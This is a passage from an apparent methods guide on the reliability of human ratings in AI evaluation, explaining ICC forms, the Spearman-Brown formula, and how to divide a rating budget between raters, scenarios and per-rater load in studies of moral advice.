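Researchers can split the variance further. Stanford AIMS Lab's version for AI evaluation has seven components, one each for models, questions and raters and one for every combination of them. In the hypothetical study, the variance of 0.4 between responses would divide into differences between the two systems, differences between the 20 scenarios, and differences between the systems that vary by scenario. A high ICC could therefore come mainly from raters scoring some scenarios higher than others, even if they can hardly tell the two systems apart.

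The theory also applies when the raters are AI models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI grading of language learners, treats the choice of prompt, the choice of model and variation between runs as sources of error.

### The forms of the ICC

The same ratings can produce very different ICCs. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) calculated six forms of the coefficient for one example with four judges and six targets, and the values ranged from 0.17 to 0.91.

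The first number in their notation describes the raters. In form 1, a different set of raters judges each response. In forms 2 and 3, the same raters judge every response, but form 2 is for researchers who want to generalise to other raters, while form 3 is for those interested only in these raters. The second number is the number of ratings behind each score, so ICC(2,1) is for one rater and ICC(2,5) is for the average of five. *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) uses letters instead: A for absolute agreement, which counts differences in severity between raters as error, and C for consistency, which ignores them.

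| Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | What counts as error | Example: one judge | Example: average of four | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k) | ICC(1) and ICC(k) | Severity and remainder, which the design can't separate | 0.17 | 0.44 | Other raters would give this response a similar score (each response has its own raters) |
| ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,1) and ICC(A,k) | Severity and remainder | 0.29 | 0.62 | Other raters would give this response a similar score (the same raters judge everything) |
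| ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,1) and ICC(C,k) | Remainder only | 0.71 | 0.91 | This response is better than that one (the same raters judge both) |

The published figures imply a variance of about 2.6 between targets, 5.2 between judges and 1.0 in the remainder, so a coefficient that ignores differences in the judges' severity leaves out most of the variation.

Both the 0.17 and the 0.29 count severity as error, but the 0.17 is lower because it comes from form 1, which doesn't suit these data. Form 1 assumes that each response has its own raters, so that differences in severity spread out the responses' averages, and it subtracts an allowance for that spread. Here the same judges rate every response, so severity adds no such spread and the formula subtracts too much. The same problem affects the example of the three judges and ten counsellors. Tinsley and Weiss give an ICC of 1.00 if severity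 doesn't count as error and 0.18 if it does, but the 0.18 comes from form 1, and form 2 gives 0.36.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three single-rater forms. If the three values are nearly equal, the raters don't differ systematically. If consistency is higher than absolute agreement, the raters do differ systematically, and form 1 is misleading.

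Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency is a legitimate measure of reliability. J. J. Bartko advised against ever using it for raters. Shrout and Fleiss replied that when the same judges rate everything and the researcher only wants to correlate the scores with something else, differences in the judges' severity can't affect the result, so counting them makes the ratings look less reliable than they are. The same reasoning applies when one panel compares two AI systems.

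Shrout and Fleiss linked consistency to the assumption that the judges in the study are the only ones of interest. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that this is hardly ever true. Even a convenience sample of raters comes from a wider population, and anyone who repeated the study would probably recruit other people. On their view, a researcher can ignore differences in raters' severity and still generalise to other raters. Their approach is better for moral advice, since few readers care what one particular group of Prolific users thought.

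### How averaging raises reliability

Averaging several raters' scores leaves the differences between responses intact but reduces the error. If the raters' errors are independent, the error variance of an average of k ratings is one rater's error variance divided by k. (This k is the number of ratings per response, which earlier sections write as K.) The reliability of the average is therefore:

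R_k = response variance / (response variance + error variance / k)

Now let r be the reliability of one rater, and choose units in which the total variance of one rater's scores is 1. The response variance is then r and the error variance is 1 − r, which gives:

R_k = r / (r + (1 − r) / k)

Multiplying the top and bottom by k produces the Spearman-Brown formula, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who both published it in 1910:

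R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

A researcher can also turn the formula round to find how many raters a target reliability requires:

k = R_k (1 − r) / (r (1 − R_k))

For a target of 0.80, this simplifies to 4 × (1 − r) / r. In the hypothetical study, absolute scores need 4 × 0.80 / 0.20 = 16 raters per response. Consistency needs 4 × 1.1 / 0.4 = 11, provided that the same 11 people judge every response. For 40 responses, that is 640 ratings for absolute scores or 440 for consistency, both more than the budget of 400. The budget allows ten ratings per response, which gives a reliability of 0.71 for absolute scores and 0.78 for consistency. Each extra rater helps less than the one before. Going from one rater to ten raises the reliability of absolute scores from 0.20 to 0.71, but adding ten more raises it only to 0.83.

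If one rater's reliability is 0.40, six raters are enough to bring the average to 0.80.

### Two tests of the formula

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, asked six chatbots 42 questions that patients might have about diabetic kidney disease. Five clinicians scored all 252 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. For empathy, on a scale from 1 to 5, ICC(2,1) was 0.552. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the five clinicians' average:

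5 × 0.552 / (1 + 4 × 0.552) = 2.760 / 3.208 = 0.860

Yu and colleagues report an ICC(2,5) of 0.860, which matches the formula exactly, and their other five pairs of coefficients fit it to within 0.001. This only confirms the arithmetic, because both coefficients in each pair come from the same ratings.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, ran a more demanding test. They used WordSim-353, 353 word pairs that people had scored for similarity of meaning, and twice collected 13 new ratings of every pair. With one rating per pair from each collection, Krippendorff's alpha between the two collections was 0.574. With averages of 13 ratings, it was 0.940, compared with the 0.946 that the formula predicts from the single-rating figure. They also applied the formula to only two ratings per pair, and its predictions closely followed the measured reliability up to 13 ratings.

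Ethics is more contentious than word similarity, but the same formula applies to both, provided that raters' errors are independent. If most raters are impressed by long answers, for instance, averaging won't remove that preference, and the ICC will count its effect as a real difference between responses.

Scores are also no longer independent if raters discuss and adjust them, and ten Hove and colleagues point out that an ICC then no longer measures reliability. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by having their clinicians discuss disagreements only over 30 practice answers, then score the 252 study answers independently. The clinicians also had 90 minutes of training, so the ICCs apply to clinicians with similar preparation, and a panel without it might be less reliable.

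### What the average can hide

Yu and colleagues treated an ICC of at least 0.75 as acceptable. The ICC for the average of their five raters met this threshold on all six measures, but the single-rater ICC fell below it for accuracy (0.647), empathy (0.552) and overall quality (0.678). For the other three measures, which were detailed checklists of information quality, the single-rater ICC ranged from 0.841 to 0.855.

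The five-rater figures suit the study's results, because Yu and colleagues averaged the clinicians' scores before comparing the chatbots. If anything, the 0.860 for empathy is slightly low for that comparison, because it counts differences in how severely the clinicians score as error, even though all five judged every answer. But a hospital that had one clinician check a chatbot's answers for empathy would get a reliability of about 0.55. A reader who saw only the 0.860 might think that clinicians largely agree about empathy, when about 45% of the variation in one clinician's scores comes from something other than the answers.

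With enough raters, an average can look reliable even when the individuals barely agree. The average of five raters has a reliability of 0.80 if one rater's reliability is 0.44, and the average of fifty reaches the same level if one rater's is only 0.07. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average, which is high mostly because the group was large.

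A small panel's average may still be unreliable when its raters agree weakly. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study of chatbots' answers about recovery from back surgery, used three raters. For relevance, the ICC was 0.154 for a single rater and only 0.353 for the average of all three. For patient safety, the figures were 0.246 and 0.494. The study treats its comparisons of the chatbots on relevance, clarity and safety as provisional.

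By the Spearman-Brown formula, that study would need 22 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 for relevance. But the 95% confidence interval for the single-rater ICC runs from 0.030 to 0.290, so the number needed could be as low as 10 or as high as 130. A researcher who uses a small pilot study to choose a panel size should do the calculation for both ends of the interval.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the reliability of individual ratings and k-rater reliability, which is the chance-corrected agreement between two repetitions of the rating procedure, each combining k ratings per item. The single-rater figure describes how well the rating process works, while the k-rater figure describes the combined ratings that researchers use.

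Wong and Paritosh's definition also covers majority votes, such as those Shafiei and colleagues used to label moral dilemmas. Wong and Paritosh knew of no formula for converting individual agreement into the reliability of a majority vote, so researchers have to measure it. The most direct method is to collect the ratings twice. A cheaper method is to bootstrap the existing ratings and treat each sample as a new collection. For the original WordSim-353 data, bootstrapping gave a reliability of 0.953 for the average of 13 ratings, and the ICC gave 0.950. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether cut-offs like Landis and Koch's should apply to the reliability of a panel.

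### Panels in which nobody reads everything

When each rater judges only some of the responses, severity no longer cancels out. Ten Hove and colleagues adapt the consistency coefficient to such incomplete designs by counting part of the severity variance as error:

error variance = q × severity variance + remainder / k

The value of q is 0 when the same raters judge everything and 1/k when no two responses share a rater. Between those extremes, it depends on how much the groups of raters overlap. (If some responses have more ratings than others, k is the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to responses with few ratings.) When all raters have the same load and all responses have the same number of ratings, q simplifies to:

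q = (1 / k) × (number of responses − load) / (number of responses − 1)

For 40 raters who each rate ten responses, q is (1/10) × 30/39, or 0.077. The error variance is 0.077 × 0.5 + 1.1/10, or about 0.148, and the reliability is 0.4 / 0.548, or 0.73. The table applies the same calculation to other ways of dividing the 400 ratings. In the last column, the panel grows while the load per rater stays the same.

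| Panel for 400 ratings | Responses per rater | Reliability for comparing responses | Ratings per response needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters | 40 | 0.78 | 11 |
| 20 raters | 20 | 0.75 | 14 |
| 40 raters | 10 | 0.73 | 15 |
| 400 raters | 1 | 0.71 | 16 |

When each rater judges only one response, consistency and absolute agreement are the same, because there is no way to tell a harsh rater from a bad response. The drop from 0.78 to 0.71 is fairly small, but it would be larger if raters varied more in severity. These figures are averages over all pairs of responses. A researcher can protect a particular comparison, such as the one between two systems, from differences in severity by controlling which raters judge which responses.

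Standard statistical software calculates ICCs when every rater rates every response or when each response has its own separate raters, but not for designs in between. In *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (2025), ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark compared three newer methods on 48,000 simulated data sets, with up to 80% of the possible ratings missing. The best was maximum likelihood estimation of a random-effects model, which finds the variances that make the observed ratings most probable. It gave accurate ICCs in every condition and took a few seconds. The traditional one-way analysis, which doesn't separate rater severity from the remaining variance, systematically underestimated consistency.

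They demonstrated the method on ratings of 29 student clinicians' communication skills. The panel had six raters, but only two judged each student. One rater's reliability was 0.72 for absolute agreement (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90) and 0.82 for consistency (0.61 to 0.92). The software also reports an absolute agreement of 0.94 for an average of six ratings and 0.83 for an average of two. The correct figure is 0.83, because each student's score is the average of two ratings. A researcher who mistook the panel size for the number of ratings per student would report 0.94.

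The intervals are wide partly because six people provide little information about how much severity varies in general. The estimated variance from severity was 1.09, with an interval from −0.55 to 2.73, and adding more students would do little to narrow that interval.

### Why good responses make raters look unreliable

An ICC depends on the responses as well as the raters. Suppose newer AI systems replace the two in the hypothetical study, and nearly all their advice is good. The variance between responses falls from 0.4 to 0.1, while the raters are as severe and as erratic as before. One rater's reliability drops from 0.20 to 0.06 for absolute scores and from 0.27 to 0.08 for consistency. For the panel's average to reach a reliability of 0.80, each response now needs 64 raters for absolute scores and 44 for consistency.

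Tinsley and Weiss give an example in which three judges score ten counsellors using only 3, 4 and 5 on the nine-point scale. The judges never differ by more than two points, yet the ICC is slightly below zero. The counsellors may be alike, or the judges may be failing to use the scale properly. To find out which, Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the same judges score a group known to vary.

The lumbar fusion study's low ICC for relevance could have a similar explanation. If nearly all the chatbots' answers were relevant, even careful raters would have found little difference between them. The ICC alone can't show whether that happened.

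The Stanford AIMS Lab describes a related problem with automatically scored benchmarks. Once the best models can answer nearly every question, the benchmark can't distinguish between them, though its reliability across all models may still be high.

Including deliberately bad responses would raise the ICC. If they increased the response variance to 1.6, one rater's reliability for absolute scores would be 0.50 instead of 0.20. The higher ICC would show that the raters can recognise bad advice, but two good systems would be no easier to tell apart. Researchers who add bad responses as a check should also calculate the ICC without them.

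The standard error of a response's average score is useful to report alongside the ICC because it doesn't depend on how much the responses differ. With ten raters per response, it is √(1.6 / 10), or 0.40 points, for absolute scores, and √(1.1 / 10), or 0.33 points, for comparisons in a crossed design. Ten Hove and colleagues advise researchers to publish all the variance components, which would let readers calculate the standard error and the reliability of a panel of any size.

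## Panel size: more raters per response or more scenarios

The 400 ratings in the hypothetical study cover 20 scenarios, with ten ratings for each system's response. If the researcher can write more scenarios, the same number of ratings could cover 40 scenarios with five ratings per response, or 200 scenarios with one. Using more raters per response makes each response's score more reliable, while using more scenarios lets the researcher learn more about how the systems handle moral questions in general.

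Korn and Welty (2026) of Google, in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare choosing between more raters per item and more items to judging a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. They write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), also at Google, recommend a single rater per item and as many items as the budget allows in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. The two recommendations are for different measurements, so they conflict less than they seem to.

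### The ratings behind the simulations

Korn and Welty's advice comes from two simulation studies, because finding the best number of items (N) and ratings per item (K) by experiment would take far more ratings than anyone has collected. The researchers fitted statistical distributions to ratings from several existing datasets and used those distributions to generate artificial ratings.

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected the Stanford Toxicity dataset by having American crowd workers rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale, from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". To choose the number of ratings per comment, they first had ten people rate each of 200 comments. They then checked how many ratings it took for the share who found a comment at least moderately toxic to come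 within 10% of the share among all ten. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five were enough for 78%, so they settled on five. This test is rather lenient, because the ten ratings used as the standard include the first five.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot safety dataset built from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the part called DICES-350, every rater judged every conversation (a crossed design) on 16 safety criteria. Aroyo and colleagues later removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

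The third dataset, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), covers offensive language. Its raters came from 21 countries in eight world regions, and at least three raters from each region judged each comment.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Items per rater | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Toxicity | 107,620 comments | 17,280 | 20 per survey | 5 |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 350 | 104 after quality checks |
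| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 (160 after quality checks) | A subset | 60 to 70 |
| D3code | 4,554 comments | 4,309 | 40 | At least 24 |

The toxicity survey collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, which makes 538,100 ratings, or about 31 per person. Each survey had 20 comments, so some people presumably took it more than once. Korn and Welty describe each D3code comment as "labeled for offensiveness by 4,309 raters", but that is the size of the whole panel, not the number of ratings per comment.

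### How to simulate a slightly worse model

The models in these simulations rate items themselves, as a toxicity filter does, rather than give advice, and the model whose ratings are closer to people's is better. Each simulation generates K ratings per item from a human panel, as the reference or "gold" data, and K ratings per item from each of two models, A and B. Model A draws its ratings from the same distribution as the humans, so no model could do better. Model B is the same except for an error whose size the researchers control with a number, ε.

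In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated numerical ratings based on seven datasets, including Stanford Toxicity, Amazon reviews and tweets about Brexit. For each item, they moved model B's average up or down by a random amount of at most ε. In the toxicity data, an ε of 0.1 is about half the typical standard deviation of people's ratings of the same comment.

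The main metric is mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human panel's. A second metric, called Wins, counts the items on which model A is closer to the human panel than model B. A third compares the full spread of ratings on each item.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulates ratings that are categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", instead of numbers. It uses Stanford Toxicity, DICES-350, D3code and 2,000 tweets about jobs. Each item has its own probability for each category, and model B mixes those probabilities with random ones in a proportion set by ε. When ε is 0.3, B's distribution is 70% the human distribution and 30% noise. The budgets range from 100 to 50,000 human ratings, and K ranges from 1 to 500.

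In both studies, the researchers calculated a p-value for each combination of N and K. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two models were equally good. Since A really is better, a good design should produce a low p-value. The researchers looked for the smallest budget that brought the p-value down to the conventional threshold of 0.05.

### What the simulations found

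Homan and colleagues conclude that even five to ten ratings per item aren't enough for many common metrics. They write that with 1,000 items, a comparison based on mean absolute error still needs at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total.

The number of ratings needed depends heavily on how much worse model B is. For the toxicity data, the smallest sufficient budget for mean absolute error was 500 ratings when ε was 0.2, 2,000 when it was 0.1 and 10,000 when it was 0.05. Halving the difference multiplied the required budget by four or five. For the Brexit tweets, the budgets for the two larger differences were 10,000 and 100,000 ratings, and none of the designs tested could detect the smallest difference.

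For the two smaller values of ε, the successful design with the fewest total ratings nearly always had 100 ratings per item. The toxicity study with 2,000 ratings, for example, had only 20 comments. Homan and colleagues say that Wins benefits more from extra items than from extra raters, but their tables show this mainly when ε is 0.2. At the two smaller values, the best design for Wins also had 100 ratings per item in nearly every case.

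Pandita and colleagues found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. This is the most encouraging result in either study, but it applies to an ε of 0.3, where one model is 30% noise and therefore much worse than its rival. Two good AI advisers might differ by far less.

The best K also depended on the metric. Accuracy, as Pandita and colleagues define it, is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the human panel's. Total variation adds up the gaps between the model's and the humans' shares for each answer. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model does so 90% of the time. The most common answer is "toxic" for both, so the item counts as a match for accuracy, but the total variation is 0.6, with a gap of 0.3 for "toxic" and 0.3 for "not toxic".

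| Simulated dataset | Accuracy: smallest budget | Best K | Items | Total variation: smallest budget | Best K | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 | About 8 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | About 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 | About 7 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 40 | About 6 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 240 | About 1 |

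Accuracy usually separates the better model from the worse most reliably with one or two ratings per item. When each item has many ratings, the most common answer is nearly always the right one for both models, because the noise in B, the worse model, seldom changes which answer comes first. B therefore scores about as well as A. In one of Pandita and colleagues' simulations with 2,500 ratings, A was more accurate than B in 86% of runs with one rating per item, but in only 41% of runs with 25 items and 100 ratings each.

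Some of these designs have unrealistically few items, as the column of item counts shows. A few items can be enough in a simulation where B is worse on all of them, but seven dilemmas, let alone one, are too few to compare two real moral advisers. One adviser may give better advice than the other about money and worse advice about family, so a study with very few dilemmas could easily rank them wrongly.

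The advice to use more than ten raters also depends on using p-values as the criterion. Pandita and colleagues calculated which number of raters per item (K) gives the narrowest confidence interval for the same budgets. For the real datasets, the best K was 1 for accuracy and between 1 and 8 for total variation.

### One rating per item in translation

Riley and colleagues used real ratings of machine translations of 181 documents from English into German and Chinese. Professional translators marked every error and classified its severity, and a formula turned the errors into scores. The German data covered 15 systems and seven translators, and the Chinese data covered 13 systems and six translators. Three translators rated every system's version of each document, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of individual segments, usually a sentence long.

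The researchers then drew many smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often one study's conclusions held up in another. Under their measure, stable ranking probability, conclusions hold up only if every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study comes out in the same order in the second.

One comparison of more raters with more documents used studies of the same cost, for example 100 documents with one rating each and 50 documents with two. Rating twice as many documents once each gave more stable rankings for both languages, at every study size tested.

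Their data also show why this works. Two translators who ranked the systems on a single document often disagreed. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. When the same pairs ranked the systems over all the documents they shared, it rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Much of the disagreement about single documents cancelled out over many documents, without extra raters on each one.

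With only three ratings per document to draw from, Riley and colleagues could compare one rating with two, but not with ten or 100. They also warn that their advice may suit non-expert raters less well. (Their findings on how to group documents and share out the work belong to the later section on balance.)

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, considered a simpler case, in which two programs sort items into two categories and the human labels are sometimes wrong. Researchers often collect several labels per item and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt proved that to find out which program is more accurate, it is better to spend the money on one label each for more items than on several labels per item. This agrees with the low values of K for accuracy in Pandita and colleagues' simulations.

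### Why the recommendations differ

Riley and colleagues compared systems by their average scores, as most studies of moral advice do. The precision of such a comparison depends on two quantities. The first, s_d², measures how much the true difference between the two systems varies across scenarios. It is zero if one system's advice is better by the same amount in every scenario, and large if each system is much better than the other in some scenarios. The second, s_e², is the variance of the noise in a single rating.

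As in the previous section, averaging K ratings reduces the noise variance to s_e²/K. The difference between two responses contains the noise of both, so its noise variance is 2s_e²/K. Adding the variation between scenarios and averaging over N scenarios gives:

variance of the average difference = s_d² / N + 2 × s_e² / (N × K)

This adapts a formula that Miller (2024) derived in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for automatically scored benchmarks, where the noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set, which is the right assumption for a researcher studying moral advice in general rather than just 20 particular dilemmas.

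For a fixed number of ratings, N × K is constant, so the second term is too. The first term is smallest when N is as large as possible, so one rating per response is best. Ratings on new scenarios reduce the rating noise in the average difference as much as the same number of extra ratings on old scenarios would, and they also reduce the chance variation from the researcher's choice of scenarios.

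Riley and colleagues write that the choice depends on whether raters or documents are the larger source of noise. For average scores, that affects only how much a researcher gains by spreading ratings over more scenarios. Concentrating ratings on fewer scenarios has no benefit even when raters are very noisy, so the same conclusion should hold for members of the public.

Suppose that in the hypothetical study s_d² is 0.3 and s_e² is 1.1, the remainder variance from the previous section. Rater severity does not add to this noise if the same people judge both responses to a scenario. With 20 scenarios and ten ratings per response, the variance is 0.3/20 + 2.2/200, or 0.026, for a standard error of 0.16 points. With 200 scenarios and one rating per response, the variance is 0.3/200 + 2.2/200, or 0.0125, for a standard error of 0.11 points. To match that with ten ratings per response, the researcher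 would need about 42 scenarios and 830 ratings.

With only 20 scenarios, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.3/20), or 0.12 points, however many raters there are. With the ten scenarios in Aharoni and colleagues' study, the limit would be 0.17 if their scores had varied in the same way. By contrast, the expert panel in Terwiesch and Meincke's study gave only 1.5 ratings per text, so rating noise would contribute about 0.07 to the variance and the choice of 20 dilemmas only 0.015. More expert ratings would therefore have helped a great deal, even on the same dilemmas.

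These figures assume that both systems answer the same scenarios. Suppose each system's response quality varies between scenarios with a variance of 0.4, and the correlation between the two systems is 0.625 because some dilemmas are hard for both. The variance of their difference is then 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.3. If each system answered a different set of 20 scenarios, that variance would be 0.8, and the standard error would rise from 0.16 to 0.23 points. Miller calls the improvement from using the same scenarios "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparisons in general.

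### When more raters per response are worth it

The metrics that favour large K instead measure how closely a model matches people's opinions on each item. Suppose two models predict the average score people will give each piece of moral advice. Model A is always exactly right, while Model B is always off by half a point, too high for some responses and too low for others.

If the noise in human ratings is normally distributed with a variance of 1.1, A's predictions miss the human score by an average of 0.84 points and B's by 0.93 when each response has one rating. Most of this apparent error comes from noise in the human ratings. With ten ratings per response, the averages fall to 0.26 and 0.52, which makes A's advantage much clearer. With a total of 200 ratings, the gap between the models is about 2.9 standard errors if 200 responses are rated once each and 3.4 if 20 responses are rated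 ten times each.

The errors in Homan and colleagues' simulation have the same pattern. Model B's averages move up on some items and down on others, so its mean over many items is the same as A's. A study that compared only overall means, as Riley and colleagues did, couldn't detect the difference, however many raters it used. But when people score two systems' advice directly, there are no reference ratings for the systems to match. Homan and colleagues say researchers could adapt their method to such studies by simulating only the scores each system's outputs receive and using a different metric, but their published results don't include that case.

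Some questions about moral advice do concern individual responses. Two pieces of advice can both average 4, one because everyone finds it mediocre and the other because half the raters give it a 1 and half give it a 7. A researcher who wants to know which advice divides people needs several, probably many, ratings of each response. If 30% of people would find a response offensive, a panel of three has a 34% chance of including none of them. With ten raters that chance is 3%, but the 95% margin of error on the percentage is still about 28 points either way. With 100 raters the margin is about 9 points.

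The same applies to a company deciding whether to publish a particular answer, or a researcher who wants to know which dilemmas a system fails on. Adding scenarios doesn't make the ratings of those already in the study more reliable.

However, even a study of the range of opinion may do better with more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tests how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel, using three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. A second additional label on an item improved the predictions about a third as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons where the aim was to cover many items, spreading a fixed budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and in 14 it did significantly better. A researcher who wants a rough picture of opinion on many dilemmas, rather than an exact picture of a few, may therefore want to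 spread the ratings over more dilemmas.

### When scenarios are expensive

The comparison so far leaves out the work of adding scenarios. Somebody has to find or write each dilemma, check that it is clear and, in studies like Terwiesch and Meincke's, obtain a human adviser's answer. If this takes a lot of work, it makes sense to collect more ratings for each scenario.

Let c_s be the cost of a scenario and c_r the cost of one rating. Each scenario has two responses with K ratings each, so the total cost is:

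cost = N × (c_s + 2 × K × c_r)

The variance from the earlier formula can be written as (s_d² + 2s_e²/K) / N. For a fixed budget, N is the budget divided by (c_s + 2Kc_r), so the variance is proportional to:

(s_d² + 2 × s_e² / K) × (c_s + 2 × K × c_r)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on K. One, 2Kc_r × s_d², grows with K because money spent on ratings is no longer available for scenarios. The other, 2c_s × s_e² / K, shrinks with K because the ratings become less noisy. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

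K* = √((c_s / c_r) × (s_e² / s_d²))

Survey statisticians use the same reasoning to decide how many households to interview in each place. The place corresponds to the scenario and the household to the rating. A United Nations handbook combines costs and variances in this way for a household survey in Laos.

If a scenario costs as much as 30 ratings, K* in the hypothetical study is √(30 × 1.1 / 0.3), or about 10. A budget worth 1,000 ratings would then pay for 20 scenarios and 400 ratings, which is the original design. The table compares the alternatives at this cost with those when scenarios are free.

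| Ratings per response | Scenarios, if free (400 ratings) | Standard error | Scenarios, if each costs 30 ratings (total budget 1,000) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.11 | 31 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.12 | 29 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.14 | 25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.16 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 14 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.27 | 9 | 0.20 |

The number of ratings per response (K) matters little near the optimum. When scenarios are expensive, 5 to 20 ratings per response give almost the same standard error. Collecting only one is a serious mistake, though, because most of the budget then goes on scenarios and too little on ratings.

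An expensive panel should spread its ratings over more scenarios than a cheap one. Terwiesch and Meincke paid Prolific users $15 for about ten texts, or $1.50 per rating, so a cost ratio of 30 would mean that each scenario costs $45. They paid experts $250 for ten texts, or $25 per rating. For the same $45 scenario, the ratio falls to 1.8 and K* to about 2.6, if experts' ratings are as noisy as other people's. If their ratings are less noisy, K* is lower still.

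Sometimes researchers can't get more scenarios, even with a larger budget. Terwiesch and Meincke, for example, could use only columns newer than GPT-4's training data. Once a researcher has used every suitable scenario, only adding raters can reduce the error further, and the first term of the variance formula shows how soon that stops helping.

### Applying the results to moral advice

These datasets cover toxic and offensive comments, chatbot safety, product reviews, job tweets and translation errors, but none contains ratings of moral advice. Korn and Welty mention ethics as a subjective area where a single correct label makes little sense, which is a good reason to keep every rater's score. But moral advice may need a different number of raters than toxic comments do.

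The simulations also depend on assumptions that the researchers couldn't fully check. Homan and colleagues assumed that ratings follow a version of the normal distribution, because most of their datasets have only three to six ratings per item, too few to show how opinions on one item are distributed. That assumption could fit poorly for dilemmas that split people into two camps. Pandita and colleagues tried only one kind of error for model B, and say they couldn't afford to collect new ratings to test their predictions.

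Both simulations and the variance formula treat ratings of different items as independent. But a rater who likes one system's style will probably favour it on every scenario, and adding scenarios for the same few raters won't average that preference out. Collecting one rating per response therefore doesn't justify using a very small panel. The 400 ratings for 200 scenarios could come from 40 people who each judge both responses to five scenarios. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) addresses raters' preferences for a system by tracking raters across items. The next section covers the consequences for each person's load.

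If each response gets only one rating, the researcher can still calculate a standard error from the differences between the two systems' scores, but can't tell how much of the variation comes from raters, because no two people have judged the same response. Having a second person judge some of the responses solves this with few extra ratings.

A pilot study can estimate the two variances for moral advice. Suppose five people judge both systems' responses to each of 20 scenarios. Their disagreement, after removing differences in severity, estimates s_e², say 1.1. The variance of the 20 observed differences between the systems estimates s_d² + 2s_e²/5. If that variance is 0.74, subtracting 2 × 1.1/5 = 0.44 leaves an estimate of 0.30 for s_d².

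Twenty scenarios give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.74 runs from about 0.43 to 1.58, so s_d² could be anywhere from zero to about 1.1. If each scenario uses as much of the budget as 30 ratings, the best K could be as low as 5 or far above 10. K = 10 would still be a reasonable choice. If s_d² were 1.1, the standard error would be only about 4% higher than with the best design.

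## Load per rater: how much one person should judge

The 400 ratings in the hypothetical study could come from ten people who judge every response, from 400 people who judge one response each, or from a panel in between. With heavier loads, the researcher has fewer people to find, pay and instruct. But ten ratings by one person contain less information than ten ratings by ten people, and a person's judgment may change over a long session.

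### The design effect

Suppose each rater gives m ratings, each with variance σ². Any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, because some people are harsh and others generous. The variance of the sum of one person's ratings consists of m variances and a covariance for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of the sum = m × σ² + m × (m − 1) × ρ × σ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average:

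variance of the average = (σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If m different people gave the ratings, the variance would be σ²/m. When one person gives all m ratings, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large, a factor statisticians call the design effect.

In the hypothetical study, the variance from severity is 0.5 and the remaining variance is 1.1. With the 40 responses held fixed, ρ is 0.5/1.6, or about 0.31. If ten people rate 40 responses each, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3125, or 13.2, so their 400 ratings measure the overall mean score about as precisely as 30 ratings from 30 different people would. The standard error of the mean is 0.23 points. It would be 0.12 if 40 people split the 400 ratings equally, and 0.06 if 400 people gave one rating each.

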